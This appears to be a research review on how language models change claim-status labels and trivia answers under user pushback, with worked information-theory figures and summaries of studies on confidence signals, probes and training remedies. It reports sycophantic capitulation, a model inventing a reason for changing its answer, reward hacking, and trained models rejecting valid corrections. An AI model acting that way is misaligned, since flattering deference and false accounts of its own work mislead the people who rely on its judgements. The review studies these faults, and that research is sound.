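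An "established" label that survives pressure still multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 180 ÷ 20 = 9, because the model dropped the label from the same share of true and false claims. A "speculative" label now multiplies the odds that a claim is false by only 480 ÷ 320 = 1.5, so an undecided reader should be 60% sure that it is false. An undecided reader who doesn't know about the pressure will still feel 90% sure.

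We can combine the two labels into one figure by counting bits of information. A yes-or-no question on which the reader gives one answer a probability of $p$ has an uncertainty of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An undecided reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Being 90% sure leaves 0.47 bits, so a label given without pressure carries 0.53. Under pressure, 20% of the claims carry "established", which still leaves 0.47 bits, and 80% carry "speculative", which leaves 0.97. The information falls to

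$$1 - (0.2 \times 0.469 + 0.8 \times 0.971) = 0.13$$

About three quarters of the information has gone, although the model still labels 66% of the claims correctly.

Often a reader can't tell which reports came out of an argument. If half of them did, two batches of 1,000 claims, one with an argument and one without, contain 450 + 480 = 930 speculative claims labelled "speculative" and 50 + 320 = 370 established claims with the same label. A "speculative" label then multiplies the odds that a claim is speculative by about 2.5, and the two labels together carry 0.28 bits per claim. A reader who knew which reports came out of an argument would get 0.33 bits on average.

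The direction of the pressure also matters, because only the label the user wants loses value. If the user had pressed for "established", that label would have a value of 1.5 and "speculative" would stay at 9. So if a researcher has spent an hour arguing that a safeguard works, "speculative" beside it in the summary deserves more trust than "established" would. If half of the users press each way and the reader can't tell which way a given user pressed, both labels drop to about 1.9 and the information drops to 0.08 bits.

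### When flips track errors

So far, the model has dropped correct and wrong labels at the same rate. Suppose instead that it drops 20% of its correct "established" labels and 90% of its wrong ones. It keeps 360 of the 450 correct labels and 5 of the 50 wrong ones, so an "established" label that survives multiplies the odds that the claim is established by 360 ÷ 5 = 72. The "speculative" label now covers 450 + 45 = 495 speculative claims and 50 + 90 = 140 established ones, so it multiplies the odds that a claim is speculative by 495 ÷ 140 ≈ 3.5.

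Accuracy still falls, from 90% to (360 + 495) ÷ 1,000 = 85.5%. The model drops wrong labels at 4.5 times the rate of right ones, but the break-even ratio at 90% accuracy is 9. The information in the labels falls only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.48 bits.

A reader who sees the whole exchange learns even more, because they can distinguish a label that dropped from "established" to "speculative" from one that was "speculative" from the start. The table shows how informative each history is.

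| What the reader sees | Flips ignore the truth | Flips track errors |
|---|---|---|
| The model kept "established" | 9 for established | 72 for established |
| The model dropped "established" | 9 for established | 2 for established |
| The model said "speculative" from the start | 9 for speculative | 9 for speculative |
| Information | 0.53 bits | 0.60 bits |

In the first case, the reader can ignore the flips and recover all the information in the original labels. In the second, the challenge raises the available information from 0.53 to 0.60. The user, who saw both labels, is better informed as a result, but a colleague who receives only the final labels is worse informed.

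The climate test can't show which case real status labels resemble. Its users always asked for a wrong label, so a model that always obeyed would have been reliably wrong. But in ordinary use, some users who doubt a claim are right.

### An objection and a supplied answer

Something steadier may underlie a label that changes this much, such as the model's confidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this by tracking four confidence signals through the same conversations. The experiments used short factual questions, not status labels, and mostly open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

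Tran first separated the user's objection from the alternative answer that usually comes with it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then varied the user's second message while keeping the model's first answer the same.

| The user's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 8 |
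| Objects, with no other answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer, no objection | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer, no objection | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Most of the effect came from the answer the user supplied rather than from the objection. Stating the right answer corrected nearly as many errors without an objection as with one, and a wrong answer caused more errors when stated alone than with an objection. Most of the right answers counted as "lost" after the user supplied the right one are scoring mistakes, because the first answer was already correct in another form.

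An objection alone made the model abandon 60% of its right answers but correct only 15% of its wrong ones. According to the paper's summary, answers "almost never change" unless the user supplies an answer. That is true when the user asks again or agrees, but not when the user objects. Everyday phrasing gave a similar result for corrections. "I think it's" followed by the right answer corrected 29.5% of all answers, while "I think you might be off" corrected 4.5%.

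Telling a model that its answer to a trivia question is wrong doesn't indicate which of the many other possible answers is right. But rejecting the label "established" leaves only "speculative" on a two-label scale, and only two options on a three-label scale. Objections to status labels are probably more like supplied answers than Tran's objections were, so they should move labels in the user's direction more reliably.

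### Four kinds of confidence

The four signals were:

- stated confidence
- likelihood, meaning how probable the model finds the words of its own answer
- a probe, a simple classifier that Tran trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether its first answers were right, and then left unchanged
- a self-check, which asks the model whether its answer is true and records the probability of "true"

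If all four measured one underlying belief, they should rise and fall together. The table shows their average changes on the 200 questions, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Signal | User asks again | User agrees | User objects, gives wrong answer | User objects, gives right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Likelihood | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
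| Probe | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.17 |
| Self-check | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.26 | 0.00 |

The model's stated confidence fell whatever the user did, even when the user suggested the right answer and accuracy rose to 84.5%. Likelihood rose when the model merely repeated itself. The self-check changed little on average, except when the user pushed a wrong answer.

The probe's score rose both when the model adopted the right answer and when it stuck to a wrong one. After the model was asked again, the score was higher on 79 of the 80 distinct questions the model still got wrong. Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, not the truth.

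The signals also differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. Likelihood, the probe and the self-check all started at about 0.85. After the user objected and urged a wrong answer, likelihood fell to 0.63 and the probe to 0.65, but the self-check stayed at 0.86. The AUROC for stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73.

The self-check is therefore the best candidate for a steadier signal. When the model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, the probability it gave to its current answer being true fell by 0.85 on average, so it usually rated the new answer as unlikely to be true. Anyone could run the same check after a model changes a status label. But the result comes from 30 switched answers by one small model on one set of questions.

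### Errors that survive

In these conversations, whether the model sticks with an answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. When the model was asked again, all 81 wrong answers were still wrong, 67 of them in exactly the same words, and 114 of the 119 right answers were still right.

Asking again, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of those 81 errors, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. When the user let the model decline to answer, it declined on 94% of these errors but also on 62% of the answers it had kept right, so a declined answer had only about 1.5 times higher odds of being an error.

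Real evidence corrected errors far more often when it contained the answer. Across four models, one retrieved sentence that included the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors. A sentence without it corrected only 2% to 12%, and it lowered accuracy on answers the models had previously kept right to between 30% and 78%. The climate test showed a similar recovery once the prompt included the authors' explanation.

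Much of the detailed pattern may not extend beyond Qwen2.5-7B. On questions the probe had not seen in training, it also rose on persistent errors in Llama-3-8B, but not reliably in four other models. Stated confidence fell consistently only in Qwen2.5-7B, and it rose in Microsoft's Phi-4. Tran did not test any closed commercial models. Tran registered two predictions in advance, of which one failed and the other was inconclusive. Most of the findings are therefore exploratory, although two later preregistered studies covered the persistent errors, and one of them also covered the retrieved sentences.

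### Confidence that says nothing

A model's stated confidence can carry almost no information even before anyone objects. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions. It answered 57.2% correctly but reported close to full confidence 97.7% of the time. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554 (0.5 is chance).

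Other signals from the same model did better. The spread of probability over the first word of the answer scored 0.70, and probes of the model's internal activity scored 0.62 to 0.84. Answering each question ten times scored 0.999, but that figure is misleading because Cacioli counted the correct answers among the ten, which requires an answer key. A reader without one can only see how far the answers agree. In a separate set of 2,000 questions, the model got 729 wrong all ten times, and for some of those it presumably gave the same wrong answer each time.

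Training on such counts made the model's stated confidence more informative, but only on the second attempt. The first failed because Cacioli had kept only questions that the model usually got right, so it never learned when to report low confidence. In the second, exploratory attempt, the model reported almost exclusively 95% or 5%. It was right 77.1% of the time when it reported 95% and 22.3% of the time when it reported 5%. Each report shifted the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 3.4, up for 95% and down for 5%. The training also lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

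Reasoning doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested models that reason before answering and found that their confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.57. The paper suggests that writing out a long justification makes a model more confident.

### A true answer behind a false one

Some experiments search a model's internal activity for the right answer rather than for a measure of confidence. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) wrote a falsehood to match each of 25 facts and presented it in five ways to Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model. The model gave wrong replies to 29 of the 125 prompts. In 25 of those cases, the true answer was among the top ten words in the model's middle and late layers, according to a method that translates internal activity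 into vocabulary.

The researchers then removed the part of the activity that corresponded to the false word and let the model answer again. This restored the true answer in 11 of the 25 cases and made the answer worse in 3. Removing a random part of the same size restored it in none. So in at least some cases, the true answer was available and the false word was helping to keep it out of the reply.

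A probe that distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy did not provide such control. Removing the activity it relied on restored none of the 25 answers. So a probe can detect a distinction that plays no visible part in producing the reply, which is another reason for caution about Tran's probe.

These results concern false assumptions more than pushback. Eighteen of the 29 errors came from prompts that included the falsehood in a question about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France". Only four came from appeals to consensus. The restored answers are better evidence that the model had rejected the false word than the presence of the true word inside the model. The words "capital of France" would activate "Paris" even if the model had not detected the error, so finding the true word doesn't by itself show that the model had rejected the false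 one.

The corresponding risk for status labels is that the model might accept a label in a user's question without considering it, as in "Given that the evidence on stockings is still speculative, what else can I do on a long flight?" But a city's name is a single word that the model can store, whereas the strength of the evidence for a claim is a judgement about many studies. Nobody has shown that a model which writes "speculative" under pressure still represents the claim internally as "established" in the same way.

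Some models' concessions are visible in their text. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tried to detect agreement with a user's wrong answer from the text of a model's reasoning and from its internal activity. Detection from internal activity was 15.2 percentage points more accurate for a Llama-based reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, but no more accurate for a Falcon model. The paper suggests that Falcon's concessions may be mostly a matter of wording.

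### Does the label only report the conversation?

On one view, a label that changes from user to user reflects the conversation rather than the evidence. If a model calls the same claim "established" for one user and "speculative" for the next, the difference can only come from the users.

A label that flips under pushback can still carry information about the evidence. It carries none only if the model gives it equally often to strong and weak claims. In the worked example, the model dropped most of its "established" labels, but those that survived were as informative as before. Even if a model changes its labels 60% of the time when pushed, the surviving labels can be useful, provided the reader knows which way the user pushed.

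A user is both a listener and a source of claims. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tried to separate these roles. They gave four leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, exam questions along with a wrong answer that the user believed. They told the models either that the user would see the reply or that only a private grader would. The user's belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases.

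This evidence suggests the models were responding to what the user had said, not to an incentive to please him. But both versions included a sentence telling the model that its score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed that incentive. The result would be more convincing if it held without that sentence.

Other figures from Shapira and colleagues also support the sceptical view. When a prompt contained an assertion that contradicted the model's answer, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time if it came from the user and 98% if it came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. For Opus 5 the figures were 21% and 27%. If the two kinds of assertion are equally common, a change of answer in either model is only about 1.3 times as likely to have come from a reliable source as from the user. A reader who sees that a model changed its answer can therefore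 hardly tell whether evidence or a user's opinion was responsible, even though Sonnet 5 changes its answer nearly four times as often as Opus 5.

### Flips as a sign of doubt

A more favourable view is that flips are useful in themselves because they mark the claims near the model's own dividing line. The idea has a mathematical basis. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves it for image classifiers, which give each possible label a score and choose the highest. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the top score and the runner-up, $\Delta_{\text{top}}$ the change in the top label's score when somebody alters the image, and $\Delta_j$ the change for another label $j$. If the label flips, then

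$$\gamma \le |\Delta_{\text{top}}| + \max_j |\Delta_j|$$

The proof assumes nothing else about the classifier, so it should also hold for a language model that picks the highest-scoring of a few status labels. If a rewording moves no score by more than 0.1, it can flip "established" to "contested" only where the gap between their scores was at most 0.2. If a user's insistence moves scores by as much as 5, a flip shows only that the gap was at most 10. A flip is therefore much stronger evidence of doubt when the scores moved only slightly.

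Experiments with small changes gave similar results. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), six models answered slightly altered French questions, and all six lost right answers most often where their two leading options had been close. *Maya a1* (2026) shuffled the order of the options for a model that picks one directly instead of writing text. When the questions were split into thirds by the model's confidence, the answer flipped on 53.9% of the least confident third, 15.8% of the middle third and 7.6% of the most confident third. Flips therefore showed where the model was less confident, but they did little to identify the right answer, since averaging over the shuffled versions raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%.

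Flips under pushback also tend to concentrate where a model's repeated answers are split. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that couldn't see its earlier answer was very sensitive to opposing advice up to a certain level of confidence, above which it mostly kept its choice.

But pushback also flips answers that are far from the dividing line. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90% when it was challenged, and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8%. Huang and Zhang also saw flips on questions that a model had answered the same way all 21 times. Twenty-one matching answers are still compatible with up to a 13% chance of the other answer, which may explain some of these flips, but probably not all of them.

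A flip can also show that a model was unsure without showing that its first answer was wrong. A model's selectivity is the factor by which a flip raises the odds that the first answer was wrong. In Tang and Lin's experiment with a dissenting specialist, Claude Sonnet 4 had a selectivity of 1.1, so a flip raised the chance that its first answer was wrong only from about 15% to 16%. Claude Opus 4.8 had a selectivity of 11, and a flip raised that chance from 11% to 57%, though this estimate is based on seven flips.

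Some results point the other way. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that under pushback, a Qwen and a Llama model switched from right answers to wrong ones 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but from wrong answers to right ones only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. These rates don't quite measure selectivity, because a model can also swap one wrong answer for another. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" led GPT-5.2 to abandon 72 right answers and correct 6 wrong ones, while Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its right answers. A flip means different things in different models, so anyone who wants to use it as a warning has to measure selectivity for the model in question.

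A model may also draw the line between established and speculative claims in the wrong place. If it confidently labels a speculative claim "established", the label will not flip, and that stability will look like strong evidence. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure would rate a wrong judgement as perfectly stable if it resisted all counterevidence. They also found that beliefs that were unusually fragile in one model tended to be so in others, after adjusting for how strongly each model held each belief. The correlations were positive for nearly every pair of models, typically 0.23 to 0.31. Part of the fragility may therefore come from the claim rather than the model, but a shared weakness in the measurement could produce the same correlations.

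Flips measure doubt best when the experimenter causes them deliberately, with rewordings that express no opinion. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the variation between paraphrases to choose a set of answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. On three test collections of completely reworded questions, the answer sets included it 89.8% to 90.7% of the time. A standard method reached about 99% on two of the three, so its answer sets were larger than necessary.

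A labelling model could use the same method to report "established or contested" for a claim whose label changes with the phrasing. Setting the size of these label sets would require claims with reference labels. The 90% figure also holds only if later prompts resemble the ones used to set the size, so it would be less reliable if a user argued for one of the labels.

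## What makes labels steadier while leaving them open to evidence?

Some methods for steadying a model's judgements change its input, and others change the model through training. Either kind can go too far, because a model that learns to ignore objections may also ignore evidence from a new trial. To judge a method, we need to measure how often the model still changes its judgement under pushback without new evidence, and how often it still does so when given a good correction. Many studies measure only the first, and most score answers or the tone of replies instead of labels such as "established" and "speculative".

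### Labelling in a fresh context

One simple procedure is to ask for the label in a new conversation that contains the claim and the evidence but not the user's opinion. Nobody seems to have tested this on labels like "established" and "speculative". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested something similar in *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), which compared questions with assertions of the same content.

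The experiment used 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. Each question also had ten versions written as statements. Some were plain assertions, while others expressed a belief ("I believe that") or a conviction ("I am convinced that"), sometimes with "the user" in place of "I". Each statement either affirmed or denied the point in question. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times. Two models then graded each reply from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

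Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. Convictions produced the most sycophancy, followed by beliefs and then plain statements.

Dubois and colleagues then tested whether turning an assertion into a question would help. In one version, the answering model also rephrased the user's message. In the other, a separate model rephrased it and passed on only the question, so the answering model never received the user's opinion. The table shows their estimates converted to the odds that a reply scores above any given level, relative to a control with no remedy.

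| Procedure | Relative odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.00 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 0.54 |
| The answering model rephrases the message | 0.38 |
| A separate model rephrases the message | 0.19 |

Removing the opinion worked better than telling the model to ignore it. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced the odds by only about a fifth.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a blog post about the experiment, advises developers to add the rephrasing instruction to their system prompts. It notes that the topics had no factually correct answer and that each conversation lasted a single turn, so the experiment can't show whether rephrasing makes answers more accurate or whether the models would still accept a valid correction.

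Rephrasing a question could also remove evidence. If a user says, "I don't think stockings work, because a new trial with 5,000 passengers found no benefit," the question "Do stockings work?" omits both the opinion and the trial. A fresh context used to assign status labels would have to include the trial, and nobody has tested how reliably a model can separate such evidence from the user's opinion. A fresh context also doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks. In Tran's experiment, starting a new chat corrected none of the persistent errors.

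### Hiding who is speaking

Removing the author's name from a claim should prevent the model from inferring the strength of the evidence from the author's nationality or job title. This is still a proposal for status labels, and it would remove relevant information when the source is part of the evidence, as when a manufacturer ran the trials.

Hiding who supplied the evidence may help too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* gave four open models a note with supporting evidence after they had answered a question wrongly. The prompt presented the note either as a reference or, with the words "I think", as the user's own claim. All four models corrected their answers less often when the note was presented as the user's claim. The correction rate fell from 60.7% to 53.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 59.8% to 44.7% in Gemma-3-4B. Presenting a study without saying that the user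 brought it up may therefore make a model more willing to change a label when it should.

### Several wordings, written criteria and recorded reasons

Taking the most common label over several rewordings reduces how often the label changes. Suppose a model labels a claim "established" under 80% of wordings and "contested" under the rest. Two users who each choose a wording at random will get different labels 32% of the time. If each takes the majority label over five random wordings, their labels will differ 11% of the time.

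Voting takes five times as much computation and can reinforce an error. If "contested" is the right label in this example, voting raises the chance of choosing the wrong one from 80% to 94%. Voting also doesn't protect against pushback if the user's objection appears in every version of the prompt.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) applies majority voting during training, using a model's majority answer across several wordings of a prompt as the target for the other wordings. Agreement also improved on prompt formats left out of training. The method needs no answer key, so like voting, it reinforces a wrong answer when most of the answers are wrong. Rewordings add no new evidence, so agreement across them can't show whether the model would still change its answer if given some.

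Written criteria made human GRADE raters much more consistent, but they don't stop a model from deferring to a user. In the climate test, the models had the assessment's criteria in their prompts, and many still gave the label the user asked for.

A prompt can also include rules about when to change an answer. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a code of conduct that puts evidence before social compliance. Models answered medical questions, then faced three turns of pressure, such as a senior doctor's disagreement or a warning that another answer would be safer. With the code, Qwen3-4B had abandoned 5.1% of its right answers by the third turn, down from 19.6% without it. Llama-3.1-8B still abandoned 92.0%, down from 98.5%.

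*Room to Reconsider* tested a simpler rule, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and found no measurable effect. The model abandoned 7.3% of its right answers with the rule and 7.9% without it, and corrected 14.2% of its wrong answers with the rule and 13.4% without it. Its replies had to be short, which may have left no room to apply the rule. Tang and Lin's evidence gate, a similar instruction, worked better against bare disagreement than against arguments.

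Prompts that reduce sycophancy may also make a model less responsive to useful information. Shapira and colleagues compared the two tendencies across models, with and without system prompts against sycophancy. For half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly, and the prompt then supplied the right answer. The two tendencies were positively correlated, at 0.90 among the open models.

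Another untested proposal is to have the model record a reason whenever it changes a label. It could list the old label, the new one and the finding that justified the change, much as the climate assessment's traceable accounts explain each confidence level. A colleague who received the summary could then see that the label had changed and look up the finding. The reason would have to be specific enough to check, because models can invent reasons, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it claimed to have recalculated a counter's value.

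### Room to work out the answer

*Room to Reconsider* also shows that the length limit on a reply can determine whether pushback helps or harms. A model first chose one of four options without showing any working. The user then said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could reply freely, up to a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words), before the experimenter read off its final choice.

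The main comparisons use three open models on two question sets: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions.

| Model and questions | Token limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
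| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

Longer replies mostly increased corrections. The share of right answers that models abandoned changed much less. The gains for the Qwen models with 1,024 tokens are statistically significant, but the changes for OLMo could be due to chance.

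The earlier break-even rule explains why OLMo lost accuracy on ARC-Challenge. Given how often OLMo abandoned correct answers and corrected wrong ones, pushback would raise accuracy only for a model that started below 74.2%, and OLMo started at 76.6%. Qwen3-4B started at 85.9%, well below its break-even point of 93.2%.

The gains may come more from the extra space to reason than from the objection. The models had to give their first answers immediately, so the reply to the user was their first chance to work through the question. The experiment can't separate the two effects because it has no matched control in which a model gets 1,024 tokens and nobody objects.

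Limiting the length of a model's replies doesn't always exaggerate how often it gives in to pushback. When OLMo had to choose again without writing a reply, it never changed its answer, but when it replied in full, it abandoned almost a fifth of its correct answers on MMLU. The climate test also recorded only a single letter with no reasoning, so its results could change in either direction if the models could explain their answers.

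The same paper tested whether altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity could suppress capitulation, again with no room for a reply. At one setting, the rate at which the model abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Applying the change only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas a perfect classifier would have raised it by 6.9.

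### Training against pressure

Training can produce the same stubbornness. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* used preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two replies. One set of examples taught models to keep right answers under pressure. A joint set also taught them to correct wrong answers when given evidence. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B on four question sets.

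| Questions | Yielding, pressure examples only | Updating, pressure examples only | Yielding, joint training | Updating, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Numerical reasoning (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

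"Yielding" is the rate at which the model gives up right answers under pressure, and "updating" is the rate at which it corrects wrong ones when given a reference note. On the fact-checking questions, which are closest to judging a claim against evidence, training on pressure alone reduced updating by more than it reduced yielding. Joint training avoided that loss, but across the four models it failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

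In a more extreme case from *Resist and Update* (2026), a model trained only to resist pressure held its position in all 125 tests that phrased the pressure in new ways, but its rate of updating on evidence fell to 1%. The model would have scored perfectly in a study that tested only for yielding.

Xiao and colleagues trained models on examples of resisting pressure for good reasons. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the replies, GPT-4o filtered them, and experts reviewed a fifth. After this "resilience" training, Qwen3-4B had abandoned only 0.08% of its right answers by the third turn, and Llama-3.1-8B 0.16%. The training had to include the pressured turns, because Llama trained only on DeepSeek's correct first answers still abandoned about 94% of its own right answers under pressure.

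They also gave models valid clinical evidence against their wrong answers and compared resilience training with two earlier methods that teach models both to resist and to accept persuasion.

| Training method | Right answers kept under pressure (Llama-3.1-8B) | Wrong answers corrected with valid evidence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 11.2% | 98.0% | 35.7% |
| PBT | 61.4% | 78.4% | 68.4% |
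| Resilience training | 99.8% | 59.7% | 90.0% |

The model with resilience training rejected about 40% of valid corrections, a serious fault in a medical adviser. The comparison doesn't include a model without that training, so it can't show whether the training caused the fault.

The combined score also favours firmness, because Llama's first answers were right on about three quarters of the questions. If only half had been right, as with the better models in the climate test, the figures in the table imply combined scores of about 80% for resilience training and 70% for PBT. Resilience training would still lead, but by 10 points instead of 22.

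### Training for consistency

Consistency training teaches a model to answer as it would if the user had expressed no opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In one, the model answers a plain question and then learns to give the same answer when the prompt includes a user's suggestion. The other trains the model's internal activity to stay the same with or without the suggestion.

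Both methods raised the rate at which Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer from 67.8% to about 80%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 86.0% to 89.2% with the first method and to 86.7% with the second. Accuracy on plain questions changed little in either model. Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, and they warn that models might learn to ignore too much. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also trains with suggestions of wrong answers.

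Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four consistency methods, including both of Irpan and colleagues', and then ran the missing test by suggesting right answers as well as wrong ones. On questions that the models got wrong without a suggestion, training reduced the influence of right and wrong suggestions by about the same amount. Changing one method's training targets to take account of whether the suggestion was right mostly weakened this reduction for both kinds.

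It is debatable whether this counts as stubbornness. "I believe the answer is B" contains no evidence, so ignoring it is a mistake only if users are right often enough for their opinions to be informative. None of these suggestions came with a study or an argument, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained models would still respond to one.

The position of the suggestion matters more for pushback. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. A user who disputes a label speaks last, so a model could pass a test with suggestions at the start and still give in to an objection. Training one method with suggestions in four positions made it work at the end too, but halved its benefit at the start in Llama.

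Consistency training also preserves whatever is wrong with the model's own answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that this training reliably reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, but increased sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues note that the models in that study were already sycophantic. With status labels, the training target would be the neutral label. In the climate test, the better open models' neutral labels matched the experts on only about half of the claims, so training would also make the wrong labels steadier.

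Rewarding correct answers instead of consistent ones may avoid this. Gupta and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which half of the suggestions were right and training rewarded the correct answer either way. Those models still performed well when the suggestion was right. To train status labels this way, developers would need claims with reference labels, user messages that offer only an opinion, and user messages that present a real finding that ought to change the label.
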